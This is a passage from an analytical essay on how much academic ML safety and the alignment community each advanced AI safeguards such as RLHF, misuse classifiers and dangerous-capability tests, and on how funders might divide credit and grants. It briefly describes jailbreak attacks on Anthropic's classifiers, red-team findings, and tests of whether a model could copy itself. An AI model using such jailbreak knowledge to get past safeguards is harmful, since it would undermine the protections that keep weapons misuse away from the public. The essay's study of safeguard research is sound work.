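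Academic evaluation habits have a stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues cite Carlini's 2019 paper and Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering for the point that attackers usually find a way round defences that once worked, so even here universities share the credit with computer security. Anthropic also ran its contest through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding software flaws. Testing on kinds of input that were missing from the training data is more distinctively academic. Kramár and colleagues did this with all their test sets, and Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempted jailbreaks with unfamiliar disguises for the same purpose.

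People are harder to trace. Hendrycks, Percy Liang of Stanford and several other academics commented on the 2025 paper, and some of the people who attacked the prototype were university researchers. Carlini wrote his doctoral thesis at Berkeley on defences for neural networks, and Willison notes in *Career Update* that Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. But that was in March 2025, two months after the first paper, so he can't have built the first generation from inside the company. A proper count would need the training histories of all the engineers involved, and nobody seems to have published one.

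Some of what classifier developers took from robustness research is only vocabulary. An engineer at Google would have noticed that a probe missed harmful text in long prompts even if no one had taught her the term "distribution shift".

### A decade of failed defences

Carlini has made the strongest case that the academic work achieved little. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. The best accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images rose for a while and then levelled off. He also showed a defence from a leading security conference that was 92% accurate on ordinary images but, after a trivial correction to the test, only 5% accurate under attack. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025)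 adds that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate now that researchers study language models.

Anthropic's experience only partly supports the usual reply that these failures showed which defences don't work. Sharma and colleagues first tried training the main model on successful attacks, but found that the effects of this training didn't reliably carry over from ordinary text to settings such as code. This helped persuade them to use separate classifiers. But they discovered the problem in their own experiments, and a team that had never read a robustness paper could have done the same.

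The literature was probably more useful as a warning against trusting a good test result. The first generation blocked 95% of automated attacks, and a company might reasonably have stopped testing at that point. People who then attacked a system of the same design found 13 serious vulnerabilities, including four attacks that worked on all eight questions. Without academic ML safety, a company might have released a classifier on time and believed for a year that it was much better than it was.

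Carlini also advised his audience to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first. Image researchers usually assumed an attacker who could inspect the whole model and needed only one mistake. People attacking Anthropic's classifiers can't inspect them, and they need long, accurate answers to many questions. Disguising those questions can also make the model less capable. Two disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. There is no sign that Anthropic's team took the idea from Carlini, but the team's success fits his advice better than it fits the claim that image defences carried over.

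### Estimating the delay

We remove academic ML safety from January 2016 onward and, in a separate calculation, the alignment community from January 2015 onward. As with RLHF, we assume the companies still exist in both cases. The milestone is the first public frontier model with a defence that is at least as good as Anthropic's May 2025 defence and produces no more false alarms than it did.

Let q be the chance that everyone else would have had such a defence ready by the same date, and k the average extra wait in months if they would not. There was also a little slack. Anthropic had a nearly practical system in January 2025 and needed it in May, so it could have been up to four months late without delaying anything. With a constant arrival rate, the expected delay is

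(1 − q) × e^(−4/k) × k

The values of q and k come from no source and are only for illustration.

| | Community removed | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that others would have been ready (q) | Academic ML safety | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| | Alignment | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Average extra wait if not (k) | Academic ML safety | 4 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| | Alignment | 6 months | 15 months | 36 months |
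| **Expected delay** | Academic ML safety | 9 days | 4 months | 18 months |
| | Alignment | 4 weeks | 8 months | 29 months |

In the fast column, security engineers and moderation teams already know nearly everything they need. In the slow column, companies without academic ML safety research spend two years on defences that work only in their own tests, and companies without the alignment community wait for an incident or a law before they take weapons misuse seriously.

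In the middle column, removing academic ML safety causes a delay 40% of the time, so the median delay is zero, with an 80% range of zero to 14 months. Removing the alignment community causes a median delay of one month, with an 80% range of zero to 25 months.

The estimate of a longer delay without the alignment community depends mainly on when companies would have started. Sharma and colleagues say they did the work to meet commitments in Anthropic's frontier safety policy, and METR had introduced the idea of such policies. But alignment researchers didn't always take robustness seriously. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* in 2023 that the safety community had often assumed the problem would go away as models improved. If academics had not kept working on robustness, alignment researchers might not have replaced them quickly.

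Similar systems at other companies suggest the delay would have been fairly short. Cunningham and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI was also using a classifier that needs little compute followed by one that needs more, and Google had its own version by January 2026. But these companies employ alignment researchers and read each other's papers, so their systems are weak evidence of what would have happened without that community.

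In this example, removing the alignment community causes the longer delay no matter which community we assign the shared members to. The middle estimates remove these people along with either community. If keeping them raises q by 20 percentage points, the delay without academic ML safety falls from 4 months to 2.7, and the delay without the alignment community falls from 8 months to 5.7. With other inputs, the order could easily change.

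If delay is measured relative to capability, only the alignment community's figure changes much. Subtracting Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for RLHF would reduce that community's middle estimate from eight months to between four and six.

The public might not have been exposed for all of that time. If academic ML safety alone had been missing, Anthropic's policy would still have called for strong protection, so the company might have held back Claude Opus 4 or accepted many more false refusals. Without the alignment community, there would probably have been no such policy, and the model would have gone on sale without that protection.

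### Why the delay is longer than for RLHF

The middle estimates for RLHF were under two months, largely because the first paper had 24 months of slack. The classifiers had four months of slack. With 24 months, their middle estimates would fall to about two weeks for academic ML safety and two months for the alignment community.

Classifiers also had worse substitutes than RLHF did. A company without RLHF could have trained a usable chatbot on written examples, but without strong classifiers it would have had to rely on safety training, which blocked only 14% of the automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting an ordinary language model to act as the classifier, but it blocked fewer attacks, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run. Companies also had less commercial reason to hurry, because a missing weapons filter mostly endangers people who aren't their customers.

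## Comparing whole communities and dividing the credit

We can't rank whole communities from two safeguards alone. Preference training and misuse classifiers are unusually well documented, and a community that mattered little for either may have mattered a lot for something else. To compare communities more broadly, we can count the people in each and judge how useful their work was, or we can estimate the delay to each main safeguard and average the results. The two methods give opposite answers, mainly because counting people doesn't account for how much of the work others would have done anyway.

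### Counting people

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, made a head count in 2020 in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Effective altruists often defended spending on AI safety by saying that hardly anyone worked on it, and one 2017 estimate was fewer than 100 people. Leech thought such figures missed the many academics whose research helped, though they had other aims.

On one side he put the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the nonprofits, independent researchers and the university centres most concerned with advanced AI. This is roughly the alignment community. On the other side he put everyone else in academic AI research, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000 people. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant:

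relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable.
- S is the share that makes existing systems safer, which he called short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of far more advanced systems.

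Suppose, using invented inputs, that C is 0.8, S is 0.05, CS is 0.05 and SL is 0.1. The relevant share is then 0.004 + 0.005, or 0.9%, which is 810 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 162 people. A review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism. The academ ­contribution is therefore slightly larger on this estimate, even though Leech deliberately chose a harsh discount and ignored some of academia's strengths, such as its many senior researchers who can train junior ones.

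But nobody has measured these inputs. If only 1% of short-term safety work helps in the long term, the 162 people shrink to 16.

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that he saw about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. He thought alignment probably required focused attention, so people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the effective-altruism side had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the inputs above, the 110 researchers would account for 70% of the value only if the 810 academics were equivalent to 47 of them, a 94% discount.

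Shlegeris also noticed a tension between two of the post's claims. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training and TAMER, but then said that two ideas from the other side in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he had come across, so there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed alignment contributions that way. He also suggested that the real disagreement might be over how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. He later said of his post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

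Another commenter thought Leech had overlooked companies. This person's team was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics and had to build extra models to spot unusual scans and check that each image showed the right body part. This commercial work on anomaly detection suggests companies would have worked on such problems without academic ML safety, though the team could presumably use methods academics had already published.

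Leech and Shlegeris argued about the control of future systems. For safeguards already in use, we want short-term safety, so we can drop SL from the formula. The relevant share rises to (0.8 × 0.05) + 0.05, or 9%, which is 8,100 people before the discount and 1,620 after it. Even with a discount of 94%, the academics would count for more than four times as much as the 110 researchers on the other side of the comparison.

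The head count measures effort but ignores how quickly other people would have taken over, so it is not a strong case that losing academic ML safety would have caused the most delay. Leech's formula also covers all of academic AI, where much of the relevant work is capabilities research that happens to help safety. Those researchers would still be there if academic ML safety had never existed.

### Did academia outgrow the alignment community?

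Leech also forecast that academia would do more and more safety research and might eventually dwarf the contribution of effective altruists. We can check this against a dataset from 2026. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, and the compilers then searched these for ties to a list of safety organisations and funders.

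| | 2019 | 2026, without NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 999 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Safety papers with a known tie to a listed organisation or funder | 5 of 9 (56%) | 150 of 954 (16%) |

(The compilers could retrieve the full text of only 954 of the 999 papers from 2026.)

By number of papers, the forecast looks right. The listed organisations and funders supported far more papers in 2026 than in 2019, but people without ties to them produced most of the growth. The fall in their share from 56% to 16% is less impressive than it looks, because the 56% is based on only nine papers, so a single paper changes it by 11 percentage points. The search also missed some ties, since it covered only the affiliations on the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements.

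The ties also don't separate academics from everyone else. A university group counts as an insider if it thanks Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported 120 of the papers, and a company that isn't on the list counts as an outsider. Some research on distribution shift probably ended up in the dataset's separate category for truthfulness, reliability and explanations of AI decisions. If so, the 2019 figure understates how much academic ML safety research already existed.

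Academia can look huge or tiny depending on how a count defines safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a very broad definition, searches far more publications than the conference dataset, and finds about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The conference dataset has 215 from 2019 to 2023.

Like ETO's count, the conference dataset misses much of the alignment community's output. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how that community trains and funds young researchers who publish their own work in step with new model releases. People who expect extremely capable AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Companies don't publish much either. Three leading ones produced only 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024, while their staff were building many of today's safeguards.

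How much this omission matters depends on where the important work happens. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* contrasts two views. Some people think the important work happens inside frontier companies, on closed models and around the time of release. Others think it happens in universities and nonprofits, on open models behind the frontier. The conference figures are fairly informative if the second view is right, but not very informative if the first is.

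The timing of the papers is a bigger problem for our question. Only 114 of the 2,328 safety papers (5%) appeared before 2023, and ChatGPT was already in public use by then. The growth since then may help predict who will build the next safeguards, but it isn't evidence that academics made RLHF arrive sooner.

### Safeguard by safeguard

The bottom-up method needs a list of safeguards. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), has categories that include training a model's behaviour, detecting and stopping misuse, and controlling access. The table has rows for each of these, plus dangerous-capability tests. Its figures are months of delay to first deployment, given as a range from a fast scenario to a slow one, with the middle estimate in brackets. As in the worked examples, we assume OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic still exist.

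| Safeguard | Delay without academic ML safety | Delay without the alignment community | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training (RLHF) | 0–1 (0) | 0–13 (2) | Medium |
| AI-feedback training | 0–2 (0) | 1–12 (4) | Low |
| Training against jailbreaks | 0–12 (3) | 0–9 (2) | Low |
| Strong misuse classifiers | 0–18 (4) | 1–29 (8) | Medium |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | 0–4 (1) | 1–18 (6) | Low |
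| Dangerous-capability tests | 0–6 (1) | 3–36 (15) | Low |
| Restricted access | 0–2 (0) | 0–12 (3) | Low |
| **Average of the middle estimates** | **1.3** | **5.7** | |

The figures for classifiers, and for RLHF without the alignment community, come from the two worked examples. The rest are illustrative judgements. Academic ML safety gets almost nothing for RLHF because the university researchers who mattered to it worked on reinforcement learning, not robustness.

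Anthropic researchers introduced AI-feedback training in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, and in September 2023 Google researchers reported that AI preferences worked about as well as human ones for training a model to write summaries. Human comparisons cost money, so any company that already used RLHF had a reason to try replacing them.

Training against jailbreaks is the only row in which academic ML safety leads. University researchers developed automated attacks that gave companies far more examples to train on. The field's lead is small because users were already posting jailbreaks online for free, and companies were patching them because they were embarrassing.

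Monitoring a model's reasoning could not have started much earlier than it did, because few models wrote out long chains of thought until recently. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*, by the American advocacy group ARI, dates interest in using these chains for safety to the release of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Companies soon had their own incidents to investigate, so they would probably have started reading models' reasoning within a year or so even without the alignment community.

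The longest delay in the table is for dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, describes how the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. A product team had little reason to check this. Only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers concern such tests, which suggests that few academics were about to develop them, although companies and nonprofits often publish their results elsewhere. Biosecurity specialists and governments would have wanted some tests eventually, but we don't know how soon they would have got access to unreleased models. That uncertainty accounts for most of the range's width.

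### Why but-for effects don't add up

The average delays from losing each community alone, 1.3 and 5.7 months, add up to seven months, but losing both could have delayed the average safeguard by much more than that or somewhat less. The table below shows how many months sooner each of two invented safeguards would have arrived than in a world with neither community.

| | Communities that need each other | Communities that can replace each other |
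|---|---|---|
| Gain with academic ML safety alone | 6 | 20 |
| Gain with the alignment community alone | 10 | 20 |
| Gain with both | 24 | 24 |
| But-for effects (academic, alignment) | 14 and 18 | 4 and 4 |
| Shapley values (academic, alignment) | 10 and 14 | 12 and 12 |

In the left column, removing academic ML safety reduces the gain from 24 months to 10, so its but-for effect is 14 months. The alignment community's is 24 − 6, or 18. The two effects add up to 32 months, more than the total gain of 24, because both include the 8 months that the communities could gain only by working together. In the right column, each community could have done nearly all the work alone, so the but-for effects add up to just 8 months. Someone who considered each effect separately might cut both communities as unimportant and lose all 24 months.

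The Covid vaccines are a real example. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* points out that Western regulators approved three good vaccines in December 2020, so the absence of any one would have changed little. If each team had started with an independent 50% chance of success, each would have had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those three chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance of getting at least one vaccine would have been 87.5%.

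The Shapley value divides the total so that the shares do add up. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds when the contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the left column of the table, academic ML safety adds 6 months if it joins first and 14 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 10 months. The alignment community adds 10 months if it joins first and 18 if it joins second, so its value is 14 months.

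The forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere has argued that people who want to do good should use this method instead of but-for effects. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, either of whom would have invented calculus without the other. Each therefore has a but-for effect of zero, which seems strange for the inventors of calculus. With Shapley values, each gets half the credit. The method also gives equal credit to equal contributors and none to those who would add nothing to any group, and nobody can gain credit by waiting to join last.

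Sempere adds that but-for effects can lead people to choose badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both want to maximise their but-for effects, they choose the joint project, since each can claim all 15 units, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. With Shapley values, each gets 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

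Toby Ord replied that the argument works only while both decisions are open. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere, but a simple use of Shapley values would favour the second option. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, accepts that one could count only people whose decisions are still open, but suspects this invites manipulation, because Bob could commit early to his favourite project to attract Alice's money.

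Ord's argument suits our purposes better because we want to predict what would happen in a community's absence. Newton's but-for effect of zero correctly implies that calculus would have arrived on time without him. Giving him half the credit may be fair, but it doesn't mean that calculus would have been half finished in his absence. Sempere later distinguished several purposes, including coordinating a group, rewarding people and dividing the spoils, and warned against treating them as the same.

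The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly withdrew his argument that we sometimes need to consider not only the effects of each act but also the effects of what we do together. In a 1988 draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects".

Shapley values also depend on how we group the contributors, even when their actions stay the same. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that sends out reminders raises the number by 500,000. If the state counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If we instead count the ten agencies that the vaccinations needed as separate contributors, the charity's value falls to about 45,000.

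The same thing can happen with research communities. Suppose we split the alignment community into nonprofits and company teams, and neither could achieve anything without the other.

| Total Shapley value | Communities that need each other | Communities that can replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Academic ML safety | 10 → 8.7 | 12 → 14.7 |
| Alignment community, both halves | 14 → 15.3 | 12 → 9.3 |

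Splitting the alignment community increases its total credit in one case. In the other, it reduces that total and turns a tie into a clear lead for academic ML safety. The but-for effect of the whole alignment community stays at 18 or 4 months however we divide it.

With only two contributors, the extra work of calculating Shapley values gives a fairer division of the total but can't change the ranking. Each contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it would gain alone and its but-for effect, and the gap between the two contributors is the same by either method. In the left column of the first table, the middle estimates are 4 months for academic ML safety and 8 for the alignment community. If the classifiers would have come 20 months late without either community (another invented figure), the Shapley values would be 8 and 12 months, so the alignment community would still lead by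 4 months.

### What changes the ranking

In the bottom-up table, the alignment community's absence delays the safeguards by an average of 5.7 months, compared with 1.3 months for academic ML safety. These averages weight all seven safeguards equally. Academic ML safety's absence would cause the longer delay only if training against jailbreaks made up about 84% of the total weight. Giving more weight to the safeguards that companies have the weakest commercial reasons to build, such as weapons filters and dangerous-capability tests, would increase the alignment community's lead.

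Using different scenarios for the two communities could reverse the order. With the slow figures for academic ML safety and the middle ones for alignment, academic ML safety leads by 6.4 months to 5.7. This combination is hard to defend because both columns depend on how quickly companies would have reacted, and someone who thinks companies would have been slow to replace academics should usually expect the same for alignment researchers.

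A later starting date makes little difference. If we removed both communities only from January 2022, the main early papers on RLHF would already exist, so we could set the alignment community's delay for RLHF to zero. Its average delay would still be 5.4 months, compared with 1.3 for academic ML safety even with no reduction. An earlier start, such as 2004, would raise academic ML safety's average more, since it would also remove the Cagliari group's work on adversarial examples. But to close the gap, it would have to add about 15 months to the delay for both jailbreak training and classifiers. That seems unlikely because a team largely from Google discovered adversarial examples within months of the Cagliari group.

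Who counts as a member of each community matters more. Company researchers can count as part of the alignment community but not of academic ML safety, so Goodfellow's team at Google belongs to neither unless its members were motivated by the dangers of advanced AI. If we treat alignment researchers at companies as ordinary company staff, and assume that removing the rest of the community delays only dangerous-capability tests, the alignment community still leads, by 2.1 months to 1.3. But the result then depends entirely on one row with low confidence. People who belong to both communities are less of a problem, because the worked example on classifiers gave the same order with and without them, and few of them seem to have worked on the early capability tests.

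The ranking is weakest when we measure delay relative to capability, which again changes little except the alignment community's figure. That community loses its lead if its research brought dangerous models forward by more than 4.4 months. Subtracting Habryka's whole estimate for ChatGPT leaves a delay of 2.0 to 3.9 months, but RLHF was only one of the community's contributions to capabilities. *What just happened?* argues that over the past decade alignment researchers played such a major role in advancing AI capabilities at the three leading companies that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If that is right, the acceleration could easily exceed 4.4 months.

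If the companies would not have existed without the alignment community, we can't just subtract a larger number from the same table, because the safeguards might have come much later too. The two accounts of that world described earlier differ by two years or more on when capable models would have arrived, which is enough that either community's absence could have caused the longer delay.

Academic machine learning researchers in general, a much larger community, would easily rank first by calendar delay. Without their work, nearly every safeguard in the table would have come years later, since they all depend on neural networks and most depend on good language models. But the models would also have come later, so people would have had less to guard against in the meantime.

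## Using the estimates to decide what to fund

A funder who knows which community's absence would have caused the longest delay still has to decide where the next grant should go. Two US government agencies faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Both traced useful inventions back to the research behind them, but they reached opposite conclusions about basic research.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

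The Defense Department's Project Hindsight studied 20 weapons and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and two naval mines. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for knowledge in each one that its predecessor had not used. They traced that knowledge back to "events", which they defined as a new idea plus the work that first tested it. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), lists 710 events. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, estimated that an exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

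About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. About 0.3%, or two events, came from undirected basic research, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. The teams looked back about 20 years and ignored everything before 1945.

The department wanted to answer critics of its research budget, some of whom said that NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) could supply the science it needed. Between 1945 and 1963, the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The department had paid directly for more than 85% of the new knowledge in the weapons, and defence companies had paid for another 9%. If every dollar had been equally likely to help, industry and the other agencies would have supplied nearly 40%. Officials concluded that they could not rely on anyone else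 and would keep asking for money.

The percentages don't support that conclusion. NASA and the NSF had little reason to study torpedoes while the Defense Department was doing so, and they might have studied them more if it had stopped. A funder's share of the work shows who did it, but not how much others would have done in its place.

The results were also awkward for the department's own spending on basic research. In 1966, the journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that officials at the NSF and the White House science office had raised concerns about a draft. The draft stated that recent undirected research contributed very little. The revised version stated instead that recent research contributed most when it had a practical aim.

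The National Science Foundation then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas. They concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which scientists do for the sake of understanding.

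| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 military systems, 710 events | 5 innovations, about 340 events |
| How far back | To 1945, about 20 years | No fixed limit |
| Share from basic research | About 0.3% (undirected) | About 70% (nonmission) |
| Use in budget arguments | The department must fund its own research, most of it aimed at practical problems | Government should fund research that has no practical aim yet |

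The look-back period explains part of the disagreement. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events, which made up about a fifth of the total. If we drop those earlier events and assume that all the development work happened in the last 20 years before the innovation, the share of nonmission research falls from 70% to about 48%, which is still far above 0.3%.

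Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the two agencies chose to study. The video recorder was a new kind of product, while Minuteman II was an improved Minuteman I, and engineers who improve a missile mostly draw on other engineering. The researchers also classified events differently, and they counted each event once, however important it was. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, complained that Hindsight therefore gave the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement.

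Isenson himself warned readers not to use Hindsight to judge the value of science as a whole. He doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor, and noted that basic research had helped train the engineers who built the weapons.

We don't know how much either study affected budgets. A timeline by the American Historical Association places Hindsight shortly before federal science funding fell for the first time since the Second World War. Congress also banned the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. The department then ordered a review of every active project, according to *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. But the Vietnam War was straining the budget and turning many academics against military money, so Congress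 might have acted without Hindsight. The argument over the studies continues in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, where Lane (2023) accuses the NSF of using very unscientific studies to discredit the Defense Department's results.

Neither agency estimated how much later the weapons or the video recorder would have arrived without the research, so Congress couldn't have learned from either count how much delay a funding cut would cause.

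### From past credit to the next dollar

Isenson also wanted to measure the return on research spending, but his project never produced a usable figure. Each weapon combined many advances that were worth little separately, and more than 80% of the events contributed to more than one weapon system. Economists at two research institutes looked for a better method until the department ended the work.

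Funders of AI safeguards have to simplify. Suppose community A did 60% of the work behind today's safeguards, weighted by value, and has a budget of $100 million a year, while community B did the other 40% and has $10 million a year.

The funder first needs to convert the average value of past dollars into the marginal value of the next one. Suppose returns diminish logarithmically, so that every 1% increase in a community's budget adds the same amount of value, however large the budget already is. Suppose also that this amount is proportional to the community's share of the credit. For A, an extra 1% costs $1 million and adds 0.6 units of value. For B, it costs $100,000 and adds 0.4 units. That is 4 units per million dollars, so B's next dollar adds about 6.7 times as much value as A's.

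Dividing each community's credit by its budget would have given the same ratio. In general,

marginal value = e × (total value / budget)

where e is the percentage by which results rise when the budget rises by 1%. The example assumes that e is the same for both communities. If B has few people who can supervise new staff, its e might be only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for A. The ratio would then fall from 6.7 to 1.3.

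The next adjustment is for work that companies would do anyway. Suppose they would replace 80% of B's work and 20% of A's. Then a million dollars adds 0.8 units through B and 0.48 through A, and the ratio of B to A falls to 1.7. A funder should make this deduction only if "credit" means a share of the work done. The but-for effects estimated earlier already account for what companies would have done, so deducting the full 80% from them would count that replacement twice.

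B's lead is now small enough for modest errors to matter. If companies would replace 85% of B's work, the next dollar is worth 1.25 times as much at B as at A, but if they would replace 95%, it is worth 2.4 times as much at A. The table changes only one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which A and B are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B's work that companies would replace | 80% | 88% |
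| B's budget | $10 million | $16.7 million |
| B's share of past credit | 40% | 29% |
| Share of A's work that companies would replace | 20% | None: B leads even at 0% |

The budget row also shows how the size of a grant should change the choice. A funder with $5 million should give it all to B. A funder with $20 million should give only to B until B's budget reaches $16.7 million, then split the rest, giving A six dollars for every dollar it gives B.

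Funging, where one funder's money displaces money that another would have spent on the same thing, can shrink a grant's effect further. In 2011, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared researchers who narrowly won grants from America's National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed them. A typical grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years. One likely reason is that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

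Funging doesn't necessarily waste the money, because the other funder can spend it on something else. Let f be the share of a grant that displaces another funder's money, m the marginal value of the project, and n the marginal value of whatever the other funder supports instead. The grant is then worth

(1 − f) × m + f × n

Suppose that half of a grant to B replaces money that another funder would have given B. If that funder gives the money to A instead, a million dollars for B is worth 0.64 units, which is more than the 0.48 from funding A directly. If the funder spends it on something useless, the grant to B is worth only 0.4 units and A is the better choice (assuming that grants to A don't displace other funding).

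The last step is to allow for any changes in conditions since the credited work was done. In the early years covered by Hindsight, military laboratories produced 51% of the new technology and industry 42%, but industry's share later rose to 58%. Over the same period, the number of scientists and engineers outside the department roughly quadrupled, while the number in its laboratories less than doubled, so the shift may only reflect where people worked. In AI, a group that was indispensable in 2021 might now be doing work that three product teams have also started since the Hugging Face attack.

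We can apply the same arithmetic to the middle estimates, which are a delay of 5.7 months without the alignment community and 1.3 months without academic ML safety. If e is the same for both, the next dollar is better spent on the alignment community only if its budget is less than 4.4 times that of academic ML safety. This is a rough guide at best, because the estimates are for removing a whole community, while a grant adds a few researchers.

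### What funders say and do

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, dominates private funding for AI safety research. In the conference dataset, 120 safety papers credited it, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. A smaller funder therefore most needs to know what Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway.

| Programme | Money | Who could apply |
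|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety research, 2025 | About $40 million | Academics, nonprofits and individuals |
| The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, 2025–2026 | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026; grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers in the UK and abroad |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF, 2023 | $20 million; grants of up to $800,000 | Mainly American universities |
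| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 cohorts | $3,850 a week for each fellow for four months, plus computing | People allowed to work in the US, UK or Canada; no doctorate needed |

Open Philanthropy's call for applications covered 21 topics, from jailbreaks to theoretical work. The foundation has long chosen causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is a rough substitute for a counterfactual estimate, since work is less likely to happen anyway if few people are doing it. But it depends only on how many people work on a problem now. How soon the work would happen without them also depends on how many others would take it up.

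The Alignment Project's organisers argue that research on controlling advanced AI is not keeping up with the systems' abilities. OpenAI gave the project about £5.6 million, arguing that independent teams can pursue ideas the leading companies might not. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't expect to do all this work itself, although supporting outside research is also good publicity.

Government and private money can also be hard to separate. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF programme, which probably made it easier for university researchers to apply for funding. Without Open Philanthropy's money, the NSF might have run a smaller programme or found the same sum in its own budget.

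These funders mostly publish lists of grants and the work that followed. None seems to publish estimates of how much later a safeguard would arrive without its grants. Anthropic, for example, reported that over 40% of its first group of fellows later joined the company full-time, but not how many would have found similar work without the fellowship.

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, publishes such estimates. Its cost-effectiveness models adjust for what governments and other donors would have spent otherwise. Its staff have an easier task because they can count mosquito nets and look up health budgets, but a funder of AI safety could still publish a range for f and name the group most likely to have done the work instead.

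### Paying for past results

A retroactive funder pays for work after seeing what it achieved. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried this on a small scale in 2015, when they offered to buy certificates for good things people had already done. Optimism, which runs software for cheaper transactions on the Ethereum network, has done this on a much larger scale. In a round that ended in January 2024, it awarded 30 million of its own digital tokens to 501 projects that voters judged useful.

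The argument for paying researchers retroactively is that people agree more easily about what was useful than about what will be. It doesn't change the past, so a funder gains only if researchers expect similar payments in future and choose their projects accordingly.

In the arrival-rate model, a prize should be proportional to the historian's figure, which is how much longer everyone else would have taken. Group C in the earlier example had a 20% chance of coming first, and the others would then have needed another 1.25 years. If the funder pays C for 1.25 years when it wins and pays losers nothing, C can expect payment for 0.25 years, which equals the effect expected of it in advance. A prize of fixed size would reward C too much compared with A, because A's rivals would have taken longer.

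But the funder still has to estimate the 1.25 years, with all the problems of hindsight. Researchers also need salaries before they have results, so groups with savings or patient investors have an advantage. And a funder who rewards good outcomes but can't charge for bad ones encourages people to take risks. Someone might publish a new way to break safeguards, hoping it leads to better ones, knowing they won't have to pay if criminals use it first.

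### Three rules for choosing

Funders who prefer a simple rule to a calculation could fund what companies will not do. This is practical because funders can observe companies' current hiring, products and incentives more easily than they can determine who deserves credit for work done in 2017. The rule also favours protecting third parties, which companies face the least commercial pressure to do.

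However, companies may be ignoring a problem because it is impossible or unimportant. In the worked example, a rule of funding the work companies are least likely to replace would choose A, since they would replace only 20% of its work, even though the next dollar would achieve 1.7 times as much if given to B. A funder can also be wrong about what companies will leave alone, as the history of sandboxes shows.

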